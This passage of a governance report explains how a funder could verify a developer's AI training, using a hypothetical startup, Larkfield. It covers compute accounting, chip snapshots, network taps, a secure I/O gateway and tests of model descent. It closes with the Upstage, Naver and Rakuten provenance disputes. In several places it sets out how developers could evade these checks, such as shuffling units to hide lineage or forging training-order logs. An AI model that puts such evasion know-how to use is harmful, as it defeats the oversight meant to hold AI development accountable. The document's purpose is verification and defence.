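A record of Larkfield's main run could be accurate but still incomplete if Larkfield had also trained a model that it never mentioned. A verifier can check accuracy one entry at a time, but to check completeness, it has to find out whether the declared runs account for all of some total that the developer does not control, such as the hours the scheduler recorded or the amount of data that left the building.

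### Declared and undeclared uses

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large AI projects into two tasks. The first is to check that the declared uses of computing power took place as described and obeyed the rules. The second is to check that there were no undeclared uses, whether on machines the verifier knows about or on others. Replay and zero-knowledge proofs help with the first task. Baker and colleagues point out that someone hiding a violation will exploit the weakest check, so even a perfect proof of the declared runs is of limited use if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

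How much a funder has to check depends on what the developer promised. Larkfield promised to report every training run it made with its allocation, which covers only one award on one cluster. It also promised to train on nothing outside its list, and it could break that promise on any suitable computer. For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking AI chips from the factory to the end of their lives, so that nobody can assemble a secret data centre. A funder can't track chips this way to check on a startup, so even a complete record of the cluster could show only whether Larkfield kept the first promise.

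### Accounting for chip time

The simplest method compares the GPU-hours that the scheduler charged with the hours that the declared runs needed. One of the formulas in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* amounts to

$$\text{hours needed} = \frac{C}{P \times u},$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in the declared training, $P$ is the most operations a chip can perform in an hour, and $u$ is the share of that peak that an efficient program achieves.

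Larkfield's main run took about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If each chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations per second and an efficient program reaches 50% of that, the run needed 35,000 GPU-hours. It took 60,000, so 25,000 hours look suspicious even though Larkfield spent them on the run. Baker and colleagues foresee such false alarms and propose estimating the efficiency developers achieve in practice. A public operator can measure that efficiency by repeating a stretch of Larkfield's run on the same nodes and timing it. Somebody also has to read the code, because a program that does pointless work uses up hours without training anything.

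Suppose Larkfield then accounts for its whole award:

| Use | GPU-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 60,000 | Checkpoints, with some stretches repeated |
| Lost to hardware faults | 10,000 | The operator's fault logs |
| Trial runs of smaller models | 18,000 | Job scripts and saved weights |
| Tests of finished models | 4,000 | Test results |
| Unexplained | 8,000 | None |

The unexplained hours are enough to train the 7-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens, or 13% of the text in the main run. If the other entries are accurate, the funder can rule out a second model trained for as long as the first, but not the possibility that Larkfield trained on the newspaper archive. One pass through a billion tokens takes about 40 GPU-hours, or less than ten minutes on 256 GPUs, and no realistic account of an award this size will be exact to within 40 GPU-hours.

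Accounting for the cluster as a whole is much less precise. A machine the size of Isambard-AI provides about 48 million GPU-hours a year. Even in Kimpson and colleagues' best case, power readings could miss hidden work equal to about 6% of capacity, which here would be nearly 3 million GPU-hours. Larkfield's 40,000 hours are less than 0.1% of capacity. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, far more than Larkfield's award. On a public cluster, the verifier has to rely on the scheduler to identify which project used which hours.

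Power readings can help check the scheduler's records. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, and a busy one draws several times as much. If a node that the scheduler lists as idle uses as much power as a busy one, somebody may be running work outside the scheduler.

A monitor that compares a chip's electric current with recordings of permitted work would be harder to use on a shared machine. Kimpson had only three kinds of permitted activity to record, including idling. When the recordings left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A public cluster would need recordings of every kind of program its users run, and would have to update them whenever a new project arrived.

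### Snapshots saved by the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed making the chips themselves keep evidence of what they had trained. The system would work as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory.
2. The developer stores the copy. The chip either keeps a hash of it or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
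3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to those weights.

An undeclared run would leave hashes that no declared run could explain, and inspectors need to find only one. If a run uses $m$ of a cluster's $N$ chips for $t$ days, and each chip saves $f$ snapshots a day on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds one from that run is

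$$\frac{m}{N}\left(1 - e^{-ft}\right).$$

Shavit's examples use one snapshot per chip every ten days. Suppose Larkfield used its 40,000 hours to train an undeclared model on 256 of 5,448 chips for six and a half days. Each of the 5,448 chips would have a 2.2% chance of holding a snapshot from that run, so inspectors choosing chips at random would have to examine about 100 to have a 90% chance of finding one. On a public cluster, the scheduler lists the nodes that ran Larkfield's jobs, so inspectors could go directly to those 256 chips, which should hold about 166 snapshots from the run. The 40-hour run on the newspaper archive would have only a 15% chance of leaving a snapshot. More frequent snapshots would catch more short runs but slow down training, since the other chips may have to wait while one makes its copy.

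Shavit acknowledged open problems with this design. One is that the same chips also run climate models, and he saw no straightforward way for a chip to detect which jobs to record. He therefore expected some chips to be exempt, which would leave a large gap on a cluster that also serves other sciences. An operator could get some of the same evidence without changing the chips by hashing the large files that each job writes to storage. This would miss weights that a job never saved, but a developer who wants to use a model has to save its weights eventually.

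### Taps on the network

Later proposals put more of the monitoring outside the chips. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. On optical fibre, a passive tap diverts part of the light and lets the rest continue, so it adds no meaningful delay.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* compares several places to put taps. Taps on the links to the outside world would capture remote logins, training scripts and incoming data, and would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. Taps inside the building would cost an estimated 0.2–1.5% as much as the data centre. Those on the storage network would show which datasets a job reads and which checkpoints it saves, and those between servers would capture gradients and other intermediate values.

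Traffic inside the building is too heavy to keep in full. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a 100-gigabyte-per-second link would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so taps there would have to record random samples. Many of the shortest links use copper, which nobody can tap passively. There is also no known way, according to Baker and colleagues, to show from such traffic that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

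For Larkfield, a tap would be most informative on the storage network, where it would capture the contents of "public_documents_07", not just the name. But the operator could hash those files itself, so a tap would mainly protect against an operator who might falsify the hashes.

### Committing to everything that enters and leaves

Developers who want to sell a model have little use for one that never leaves the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore propose hashing all traffic on the data centre's external links. A verifier could later pick any hash and demand an explanation of the data behind it.

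They call their design a Secure Gateway Device. It has four main parts:

- **Random number generators.** Each side supplies one. Both commit to a number before either reveals it, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.
- **A warden.** Network packets carry technical fields that a sender can partly choose. The warden overwrites these with the shared random numbers or fixed values and sends the packets on at set times, which removes most opportunities to hide messages in them.
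- **A hash processor.** It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
- **Optical splitters.** These simple components, which contain no processor, give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends.

The data centre's operator keeps the original data. When the verifier challenges a hash, the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hash and repeats the work that produced the data. The facility reports to the verifier whether everything matched, without revealing the data.

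With this arrangement, neither side has to trust a chip that the other supplied. The operator uses the splitters to confirm that nothing except hashes reaches the verifier, and the verifier uses them to confirm that nobody has changed the hashes. Both still depend on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that every cable passes through the device and that no hidden radio link bypasses it. Very short messages could be guessed from their hashes, so the device has to hash more data at a time.

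Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a data centre in which 100,000 GPUs answer users' requests all year. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes, on drives costing about 22.5 million euros, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Larkfield's 6 terabytes of training text and nearly 10 terabytes of checkpoints would fit on one 28-terabyte drive, which costs about 500 euros.

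The device would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out, but it would not stop anyone from running that work or limit hidden messages coming in. The largest remaining gap is that the small differences a verifier has to tolerate between the original output and a repeat could carry information. The design is mainly for centres that run finished models. For a training cluster, the verifier would have to repeat the training to explain exported weights, which brings all the difficulties of replay.

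### What exists so far

Nobody has reported building the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues tested a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They call the proposal "conceptual for now" but argue that its parts are familiar. The German stock exchange, for example, uses fast programmable taps to timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

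*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes many of the approaches as "not yet ready to deploy at scale". Participants paid particular attention to proving which finished model is running, and named evidence about training as a direction for future research. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but might be able to within a few years of serious effort.

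A funder can question people in the meantime. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need no new technology. How well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the developer. At a company as small as Larkfield, perhaps only two or three people would know.

### Public clusters compared with rival states

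Most of these designs are for states that distrust each other. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes that the party under inspection owns the data centre and may have the support of its government and all the country's companies. Larkfield is only a remote user of a data centre that the operator controls. Many of the scientific projects on the machine have no major secrets to protect. If the funder trusts the operator, ordinary logs and file hashes can do much of what the gateway does.

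The arrangement also resembles the agreements that Harack and colleagues find easiest to verify, in which states pool resources for a common goal. A shared institution usually gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing what they pooled. EuroHPC's member countries can ask for such information about the machines they paid for together.

Other parts of the problem are harder. A treaty might cover a few hundred large data centres with known owners, while EuroHPC's machines have served more than two thousand projects. Larkfield might hold several awards, or its staff might also belong to a university's project. A record that covers only one award could miss a run charged to another, so the funder should be able to look up the same people and organisations across projects and sites. It may then have to check work that is supposedly unrelated to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance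 of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics. GPU counters distinguish them better, and the operator can also read the code or repeat part of a simulation.

Users of public clusters also log in from outside over encrypted connections, so a tap outside the building would record only encrypted traffic. To show later what that traffic contained, someone would have to keep the keys, and whoever held them could read every user's sessions. Few hospitals or companies would accept that as a condition of sharing a machine with Larkfield.

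The operator owes confidentiality to all these users, including those not involved in the dispute. It could hash each project's traffic separately after decryption and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. A verifier investigating Larkfield would then open only Larkfield's branch. The award should also state what happens if a hash does not match. A faulty disk could cause a mismatch, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends agreeing in advance on steps for distinguishing such errors from cheating.

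### Runs that cross the cluster's boundary

Even if the public cluster keeps a perfect record of every job, file and transfer, Larkfield can still do part of the training somewhere else.

#### Weights trained elsewhere

If Larkfield uploads a model and continues training it, the public record shows that a file arrived and a job loaded it. It includes the file's hash, its size and the time, but nothing about the model's earlier training. The upload may be innocent, since developers often download public models to compare with their own. In that case, the file's hash should match that of the published model.

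If the hash matches nothing public, Larkfield has to supply a record from wherever the earlier training happened. The last checkpoint from that training should have the same hash as the uploaded file. An award can require the developer to provide these records before uploading the weights, when the records are easiest to obtain.

#### A run split between two clusters

Larkfield might also train the first 200,000 steps on the public cluster, rent private machines for the next 100,000, and then return. The public record would show one checkpoint leaving the cluster and another arriving, with no job connecting them. The missing steps would cover about 300 billion tokens, and nothing on the public cluster would identify them.

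The verifier may not need access to the private machines. If Larkfield supplies the checkpoints, code and data from the missing stretch, the public operator can rerun randomly chosen parts of it. The private provider's records would help show how much computation Larkfield bought there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that combine allocation logs, billing records and usage figures for each customer. Customers can spread their work over several providers, so the audits would probably need a system for sharing information between providers. A funder cannot create one, but it can require Larkfield, as a condition of an award, to name its providers and let them release its bills.

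Both clusters could instead train the same model at the same time. If they combined gradients at every step, Larkfield's run would send about 8 gigabytes per second in each direction, which would be hard to overlook. If they combined weights only every 500 steps, a 14-gigabyte file would cross the boundary in each direction about every 14 minutes. The public record would still show that the run had a second site, but not what data that site used. Harack and colleagues assume that training across several data centres will become possible with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must also cover small data centres. For runs in which several owners each contribute a few chips, Shavit proposed inspecting all the chips as if they had a single owner. EuroHPC could do this across its own sites but not on a private provider's machines.

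#### Final training after export

In the most ordinary case, Larkfield downloads the last checkpoint and fine-tunes it at its own office. The public record includes the checkpoint's hash but ends when the file leaves the cluster, so it doesn't show the fine-tuning. This last stage may need so few GPU-hours that a handful of rented GPUs can finish it in a day or two, with a small bill as the only trace.

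To continue the record, Larkfield would have to hash the fine-tuning data and settings, keep the checkpoints, and timestamp the hashes before release. The first checkpoint would have to match the file that left the cluster, and the last would have to match the released model. Because fine-tuning is so short, the funder could then ask the public operator to repeat all of it. The award would have to reserve some GPU-hours for this check after the main run and delay the final payment or approval until the check is complete.

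## Tying a later model to the record

A funder may have a flawless record of Larkfield's main run and still not know whether the model on Larkfield's website came from that run. If Larkfield kept recording after the last checkpoint left the cluster, a verifier can follow the hashes from that checkpoint to the released file. Otherwise, the verifier has to compare the checkpoint with the released model directly.

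Two models are identical if all their weights are the same. One model descends from another if its training started from some or all of the other's weights. Larkfield's duty to publish covers both cases.

### Matching hashes

If the released file has the same hash as the final weights in the record, it is an exact copy. A mismatch means very little, because saving the same weights in a different file format is enough to change the hash. Developers also often quantise a model before release, rounding each weight to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, and this changes the hash too. At four bits per weight, Larkfield's model would shrink from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5.

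A verifier can often solve this problem by repeating the conversion. The simplest quantisation methods involve no further training, so running the same tool with the same settings on the recorded checkpoint should produce the released file. Larkfield only has to note which tool, version and settings it used.

Hashing each weight matrix separately also helps, because developers sometimes freeze part of a model while they train the rest, and a frozen matrix keeps its hash even inside a larger model. Two separate training runs would not produce the same millions of numbers by accident. But ordinary fine-tuning changes every matrix slightly, so the verifier needs a test that tolerates small changes.

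### Comparing the weights

With both sets of weights, a verifier can measure how far apart two matrices $A$ and $B$ are:

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert B \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For unrelated matrices with entries of similar size, scattered around zero, $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 141%. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, reports a median of 9.4% between Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the base model it came from. If Larkfield fine-tuned its model and did nothing else, this comparison would probably be enough.

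A developer can hide the connection in minutes by shuffling the small computing units within each layer of the network. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and their order doesn't affect the output. If Larkfield shuffled them, its model would answer exactly as before, but its matrices would look unrelated to the originals.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the order of the units into evidence. Random starting weights put the units in a random order, and training does not normally rearrange them. If two models started from separate random weights, the order of units in one therefore says nothing about the order in the other. The basic test works like this:

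1. In one layer, pair each unit of the first model with a similar unit of the second, using every unit once.
2. Compare the positions of the paired units. In a fine-tuned model, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
3. Compute the rank correlation
$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{i=1}^{h} (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)},$$
where $h$ is the number of units and $\pi(i)$ is the position of the unit paired with unit $i$. It is 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart and close to 0 if the pairing is random.
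4. Convert $r$ into a p-value, the chance of agreement at least this strong between independent models, and combine the p-values of all the layers.

A verifier can choose the acceptable risk of a false accusation in advance. If the threshold is one in a million, an independent model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing the test, whatever data it was trained on.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the design of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens after branching from its parent, more than a third of the number used to train the parent. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. At four points in training, the p-values from the main tests ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so shared training data did not produce a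 false match.

Shuffling the units defeats this basic version too, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test. In many language models, part of each layer has two matrices whose outputs the model multiplies together, unit by unit. Anyone who shuffles one has to shuffle the other the same way, or the model breaks. The second test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two pairings agree, as they do for related models even after shuffling.

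To imitate a determined cheat, the researchers replaced this part in each of a model's 32 layers, one layer at a time, and trained the replacement from scratch to behave like the original. The test still detected the relation every time. It has no mathematical guarantee, and nobody can list every way to disguise a relation, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as real p-values should be.

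### Quantising, merging and heavy retraining

Spanner, Ritch's system, compares models of different sizes and with different vocabularies. It describes each layer by the relations it creates between tokens that both models know, which cancels out shuffled units and similar disguises. It then computes a distance between the models, from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.571 for completely unrelated ones. Ritch measured it for the usual ways of reworking a model:

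| Relation between the two models | Distance (median where there were several pairs) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit quantised copy and original | 0.020 |
| 4-bit quantised copy and original | 0.258 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.141 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 0.146 |
| Model before and after removing units from its layers | 1.056 |
| Model before and after long further training | 1.441 |
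| Model before and after pruning and distillation | 1.565 |
| Student and teacher in distillation | 1.568 |
| Independent models | 1.568 |

Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. An equal blend of two models was about equally close to both, so a merged model can descend from two runs. If Larkfield averaged its public model with a private one, a weight test would probably detect the public model's contribution. Whether the blend counts as "fine-tuned from" the public model depends on the award's wording.

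Pruning means deleting parts of a model to make it smaller. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The student never receives the teacher's weights, and Spanner treats the two as unrelated. Zhu and colleagues also define a distilled model as independent.

In a test on 83 parent–child pairs, Ritch set the threshold so that Spanner wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs from different developers. Spanner detected 82 of the 83, missing only Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta had pruned from an 8-billion-weight model and then trained further by distillation. Zhu and colleagues' second test found which layers of the larger model Meta had used. When the comparison also included unrelated pairs from the same developer, Spanner's detection rate fell to 94%.

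A false positive rate of 1% is too high for an accusation but good enough for a first search. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each would take about 17 hours and cost 30 dollars, not counting download time. A funder could use this method to search public models for descendants of Larkfield's, then examine the closest matches with a stricter test. Ritch did not test Spanner against deliberate attempts to make it give wrong results.

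Ritch audited 101 models whose makers had named a parent model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two had no detectable relation to the named parent, and several others were closer to a different model. A developer's label is useful for choosing what to test, but it is weak evidence of descent.

### What stored checkpoints add

Weight tests show that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. Suppose a competitor sells a model closely related to Larkfield's, and each company accuses the other of copying. Larkfield can produce checkpoints going back to the random initial weights, with hashes it timestamped during the run. If the competitor copied the finished model, the competitor's training history starts from weights that Larkfield had already trained.

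Checkpoints may also show where a descendant branched off. In Ritch's measurements on the public Pythia checkpoints, the squared distance to the final model fell steadily as training went on. A model that left Larkfield's run at step 400,000 should therefore be closest to the checkpoint from that step. Evidence of the branch point is less reliable than evidence of descent itself. For known lines of grandparent, parent and child, Spanner placed the parent between the other two in 81% of cases in one collection of models and 64% in another.

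Spanner can miss a shared origin after long training. Two of the Pythia runs began with the same weights and trained on nearly the same text, yet the distance between them was already 1.46 after 4,000 steps and reached 1.55 by the end. If Larkfield had secretly started a second model from an early checkpoint, Spanner might find no connection between the finished models. The funder could ask for the second run's checkpoints and compare the early ones, where the connection would be much clearer.

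### Testing a model from its answers

If Larkfield sells its new model only through a website and refuses to hand over the weights, a verifier can use the recorded order of the training data. A model predicts text slightly better if it was trained on that text recently, an effect Choi and colleagues also used to test checkpoints for declared data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that a finished model still has faint traces of the whole order, and that models derived from it inherit them.

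The verifier takes a sample of texts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ from the record, with the steps $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ at which the original model trained on them. It asks the suspect model how probable it finds each text, and computes

$$\rho\big(\log p(x_i),\, t_i\big),$$

the rank correlation between those probabilities and the training order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model has no reason to prefer the later texts. It may have trained on exactly the same texts, but not in the same order.

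The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the verifier needs many texts. With $n$ texts, chance alone produces correlations of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore about what chance would produce with 10,000 texts, but with a million texts it is ten times that expected size, which gives a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, so the verifier can reduce the number of queries roughly tenfold by subtracting the log probabilities of a model known to be independent from those of the model being tested.

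Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The traces were also still detectable after extensive further training. One model, OLMo, had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data. A test using 64 million tokens of queries still detected the order of that first pass, with a p-value below $10^{-10}$. A later version had trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, more than Larkfield's entire run, and a test using 256 million tokens of queries gave a p-value below $10^{-4}$.

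Services that return only text, without probabilities, make the test harder, but the researchers still got low p-values from rough estimates. The larger problem is that the verifier needs the true order of the training texts. A developer who wrote the order down afterwards could sort the texts by how well a rival's model predicts them, creating false evidence that the rival had copied. Larkfield should therefore publish a commitment to the order during the run, before any suspect model exists. This would also stop Larkfield from supplying a false order to deny that its closed model came from the run. If Larkfield doesn't want to disclose all its data, it could reveal the order of one part, such as its Wikipedia articles.

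This kind of test can also find honest mistakes in a record. According to its documentation, a widely studied Pythia model had trained on a version of the data without duplicates. When Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the model with the recorded training orders, they found strong evidence ($p = 10^{-60}$) that it had trained on the version with duplicates.

#### When only some text is available

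Suppose the funder has no access to the closed model, only translations that a customer received from it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this case. The first counts phrases that the text shares with each batch of the training data and checks whether later batches share more. It requires far too much text for most disputes. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified model, the median p-value was 0.3, which is no evidence, and it took 19.2 million tokens to reduce it to 0.00026.

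In the second method, the verifier restarts training from a checkpoint stored near the end of the run and repeats the rest several times, using the same data in a different random order each time. This produces near-copies of the original model. If the text came from the original, the original should assign it a higher probability than the near-copies do.

In tests with small models of 3 million weights, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-weight OLMo model and two near-copies, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, although results varied widely. For Larkfield, making two near-copies by repeating the last 1% of the run, one stretch of 5,000 steps, would take about 1,200 GPU-hours. In the small models, the method stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on an amount of text equal to 1% of the original training data, so it is better at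 recognising the published model in use than at finding a reworked descendant.

#### Distillation

Distillation is the hardest case because the weights show no relation and similar answers prove little. Ritch also ran PhyloLM, a method that compares models by their outputs. The median PhyloLM distance between students and their teachers was 0.99. Unrelated models from the same developer tend to behave alike, and their median distance was only 0.78. A verifier who relied on similar answers would therefore have suspected many of the unrelated pairs before the distilled ones. If an award forbids distillation, the evidence has to come mainly from the training data, where the teacher's answers would appear as text.

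### The accusation against Upstage

In January 2026, South Korea had a public dispute of this kind. The government was providing GPUs and other support to five teams competing to build an "independent AI foundation model". The rules excluded models made by fine-tuning a foreign one. Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B, also known as Solar Open 1.

On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had found that parts of the two models were 96.8% similar, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. If he was right, Upstage had broken the main condition of the contest.

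The similar parts were the LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm is a step that keeps the numbers inside a network at a manageable size, and it has one scaling weight for each of the 4,096 channels in these models. Ko had measured cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} .$$

Cosine similarity is misleading when all the numbers are positive and of similar size. For example, the list (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rises and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) falls, but their cosine similarity is 0.987. Their Pearson correlation, which is computed after subtracting each list's average, is −1.

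Upstage answered the next day, before about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 watching online. DigitalToday reports that its chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints and made several arguments:

- The LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, and independent models normally have high cosine similarity there.
- Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,000 tokens and GLM's about 150,000, with only some 80,000 in common.
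- Zhipu had not published its training code, so Upstage could not have reused it.
- Upstage had used some open-source code for running the finished model, under a licence that allowed this, and had since corrected the attribution.

The first argument invalidated Ko's evidence but did not show where the other weights came from. The chief executive also said that the remaining 99.9996% was completely different from other models, but that does not follow from the LayerNorm weights being so few. The vocabulary argument is suggestive at best, since a developer can give an existing model a new vocabulary and train it further.

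Ko had meanwhile deleted his report and made a weaker claim. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, he now said that the two models had almost the same structure and that Upstage seemed to have used most of GLM's training code. The claim about structure was partly true. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report*, dated 5 January, says that some of the model's settings stay close to the "proven designs" of GLM-4.5 and an OpenAI model. But two models can have the same design and no weights in common.

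DigitalToday reports that Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing the claim without checking it more rigorously. According to Newsspace (2026), he also accepted that the similarity alone was not enough to support the conclusion.

His company then published a new analysis with proper comparisons. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* includes a model called INTELLECT-3, which really is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi, which is independent of both:

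| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By Ko's original measure, Phi was more similar to GLM than Solar Open was. Sionic AI also compared every LayerNorm in one model with every LayerNorm in the other, in case Upstage had reordered the layers, and found no match. It concluded that LayerNorm weights cannot show whether one model was derived from the other, and called for tests that use more of the model.

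#### Who had checked the logs

Upstage had produced the logs itself. It kept them in a commercial experiment tracker, according to *How Upstage proved the origin of their leading AI model*, a promotional page by the tracker's maker, Weights & Biases. The press reports describe a presentation with questions from the audience. They don't mention anyone rerunning part of the training or comparing Upstage's logs with records from whoever operated the government-supported GPUs.

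The contest then held its own review, in which ten outside experts from companies, universities and research institutes read the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Upstage passed this review. Reading a log can reveal contradictions, such as a run that would have needed more GPUs than the team had, but it cannot rule out a careful forgery.

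Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air were both public, so anyone could have made a better check by comparing all their weights. The dispute ended because Ko's evidence proved unsound, while the logs made Upstage's account more believable. Nobody in the published accounts tested the logs thoroughly enough to tie the model to them, so the episode is weaker evidence for training records than the tracker company's title suggests.

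### Naver Cloud's borrowed encoder

Naver Cloud, another of the five teams, faced controversy over its model's vision encoder, the part that converts images and video into numbers the language model can use. Developers had noticed that it closely resembled the one in Alibaba's Qwen. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* gives a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a Pearson correlation above 98.9%. The Pearson figure rules out the explanation that had cleared Upstage, because it is high only if corresponding numbers in the two encoders rise and fall together.

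Nobody disputed that Naver had used outside encoders, and their licences allowed it. On 15 January the Ministry of Science and ICT still dropped Naver from the contest because it had not trained the whole model from freshly initialised weights. The vice minister said that even a team using an open model should have made "concrete, demonstrable efforts to completely reset the weights". Naver accepted the decision and did not try to re-enter. NC AI also left the contest, and DigitalToday reported that it had missed the benchmark threshold.

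The weights established the fact, but the outcome depended on the definition of "from scratch". Asia Business Daily's *Independent AI Phase 1 Results* summarises the technical, policy and ethical standards that the ministry set out when it announced the results. The technical standard required a team to design the model, obtain and process its own data, and carry out all the training after initialising the weights. The policy standard concerned control over the model, and the ethical standard concerned licences and openness about borrowed material.

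Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued that this was the wrong test because national independence depends on the right to modify and run a model, wherever its parts came from. By that standard, Naver might well have passed with the same encoder. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, found the decision predictable but wanted the government to specify its criteria as concretely as possible.

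### What changed in August 2026

Before the next round, the ministry consulted the industry and worked on clearer guidelines, according to Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*. ("Dokpamo" is the contest's Korean abbreviation.) Motif Technologies had joined the three remaining teams.

Seo (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*, a Korean news article, that ten outside experts again assessed the teams and this time also checked each model against a minimum standard of originality. After calls for stricter checks on originality and more attention to practical use, the ministry raised the points for related items from 10 to 15. Motif was eliminated in August despite having the highest score on an international benchmark. The ministry attributed the elimination to lower scores for expertise and usability, not to the origin of the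 model's weights.

The experts worked from written material and a question-and-answer session. Kim (2026) reports in *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo* that the ministry did not disclose the experts' questions or the companies' answers. The August round made originality a separate item to check, but the published accounts do not describe a stronger check, such as repeating part of a run or comparing weights systematically.

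Seo (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게*, quotes an industry executive who wants the organisers of the following round to record which version of a model and which surrounding system they evaluate, so that someone can check the results again. Recording a hash of the weights and another of the software would achieve most of this with almost no effort. Without these hashes, a company could win with one model and publish a slightly different one, and nobody could prove that the two differed.

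### Rakuten AI 3.0

A Japanese case from March 2026 began with a configuration file, a short text file that software uses to load a model. Rakuten had released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March and described it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, with about 700 billion weights. GENIAC, a government programme that subsidises computing for AI developers, had paid part of the training cost. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" without naming any model.

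Within a day, users found that the configuration file for Rakuten AI 3.0 named the architecture of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) reports that the number of layers and the width of the network also matched. DeepSeek's licence allows anyone to modify and sell the model but requires them to keep the copyright notice. Rakuten published its model under a different licence without that notice, then added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after complaints. The site reported no public statement from Rakuten.

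A configuration file describes a model's design, so on its own it can't show that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. Someone could copy the design and train it from random weights, at great expense. The added copyright notice makes training from scratch less likely, but the notice could also refer to code. Comparing the two sets of weights, both public, would provide far better evidence, but the site does not report a comparison.

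It is also unclear whether Rakuten broke any condition of its subsidy. The announcement says that GENIAC selected the company to develop models optimised for Japanese, and mentions no requirement to train from scratch. Fine-tuning a Chinese model would fit that description. Much of the anger was about the missing credit and the use of public money, and Rakuten could have avoided most of it by naming DeepSeek in the announcement. Under the Korean contest's rules, the same origin would have been grounds for exclusion.

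### Defining "from scratch" in an award

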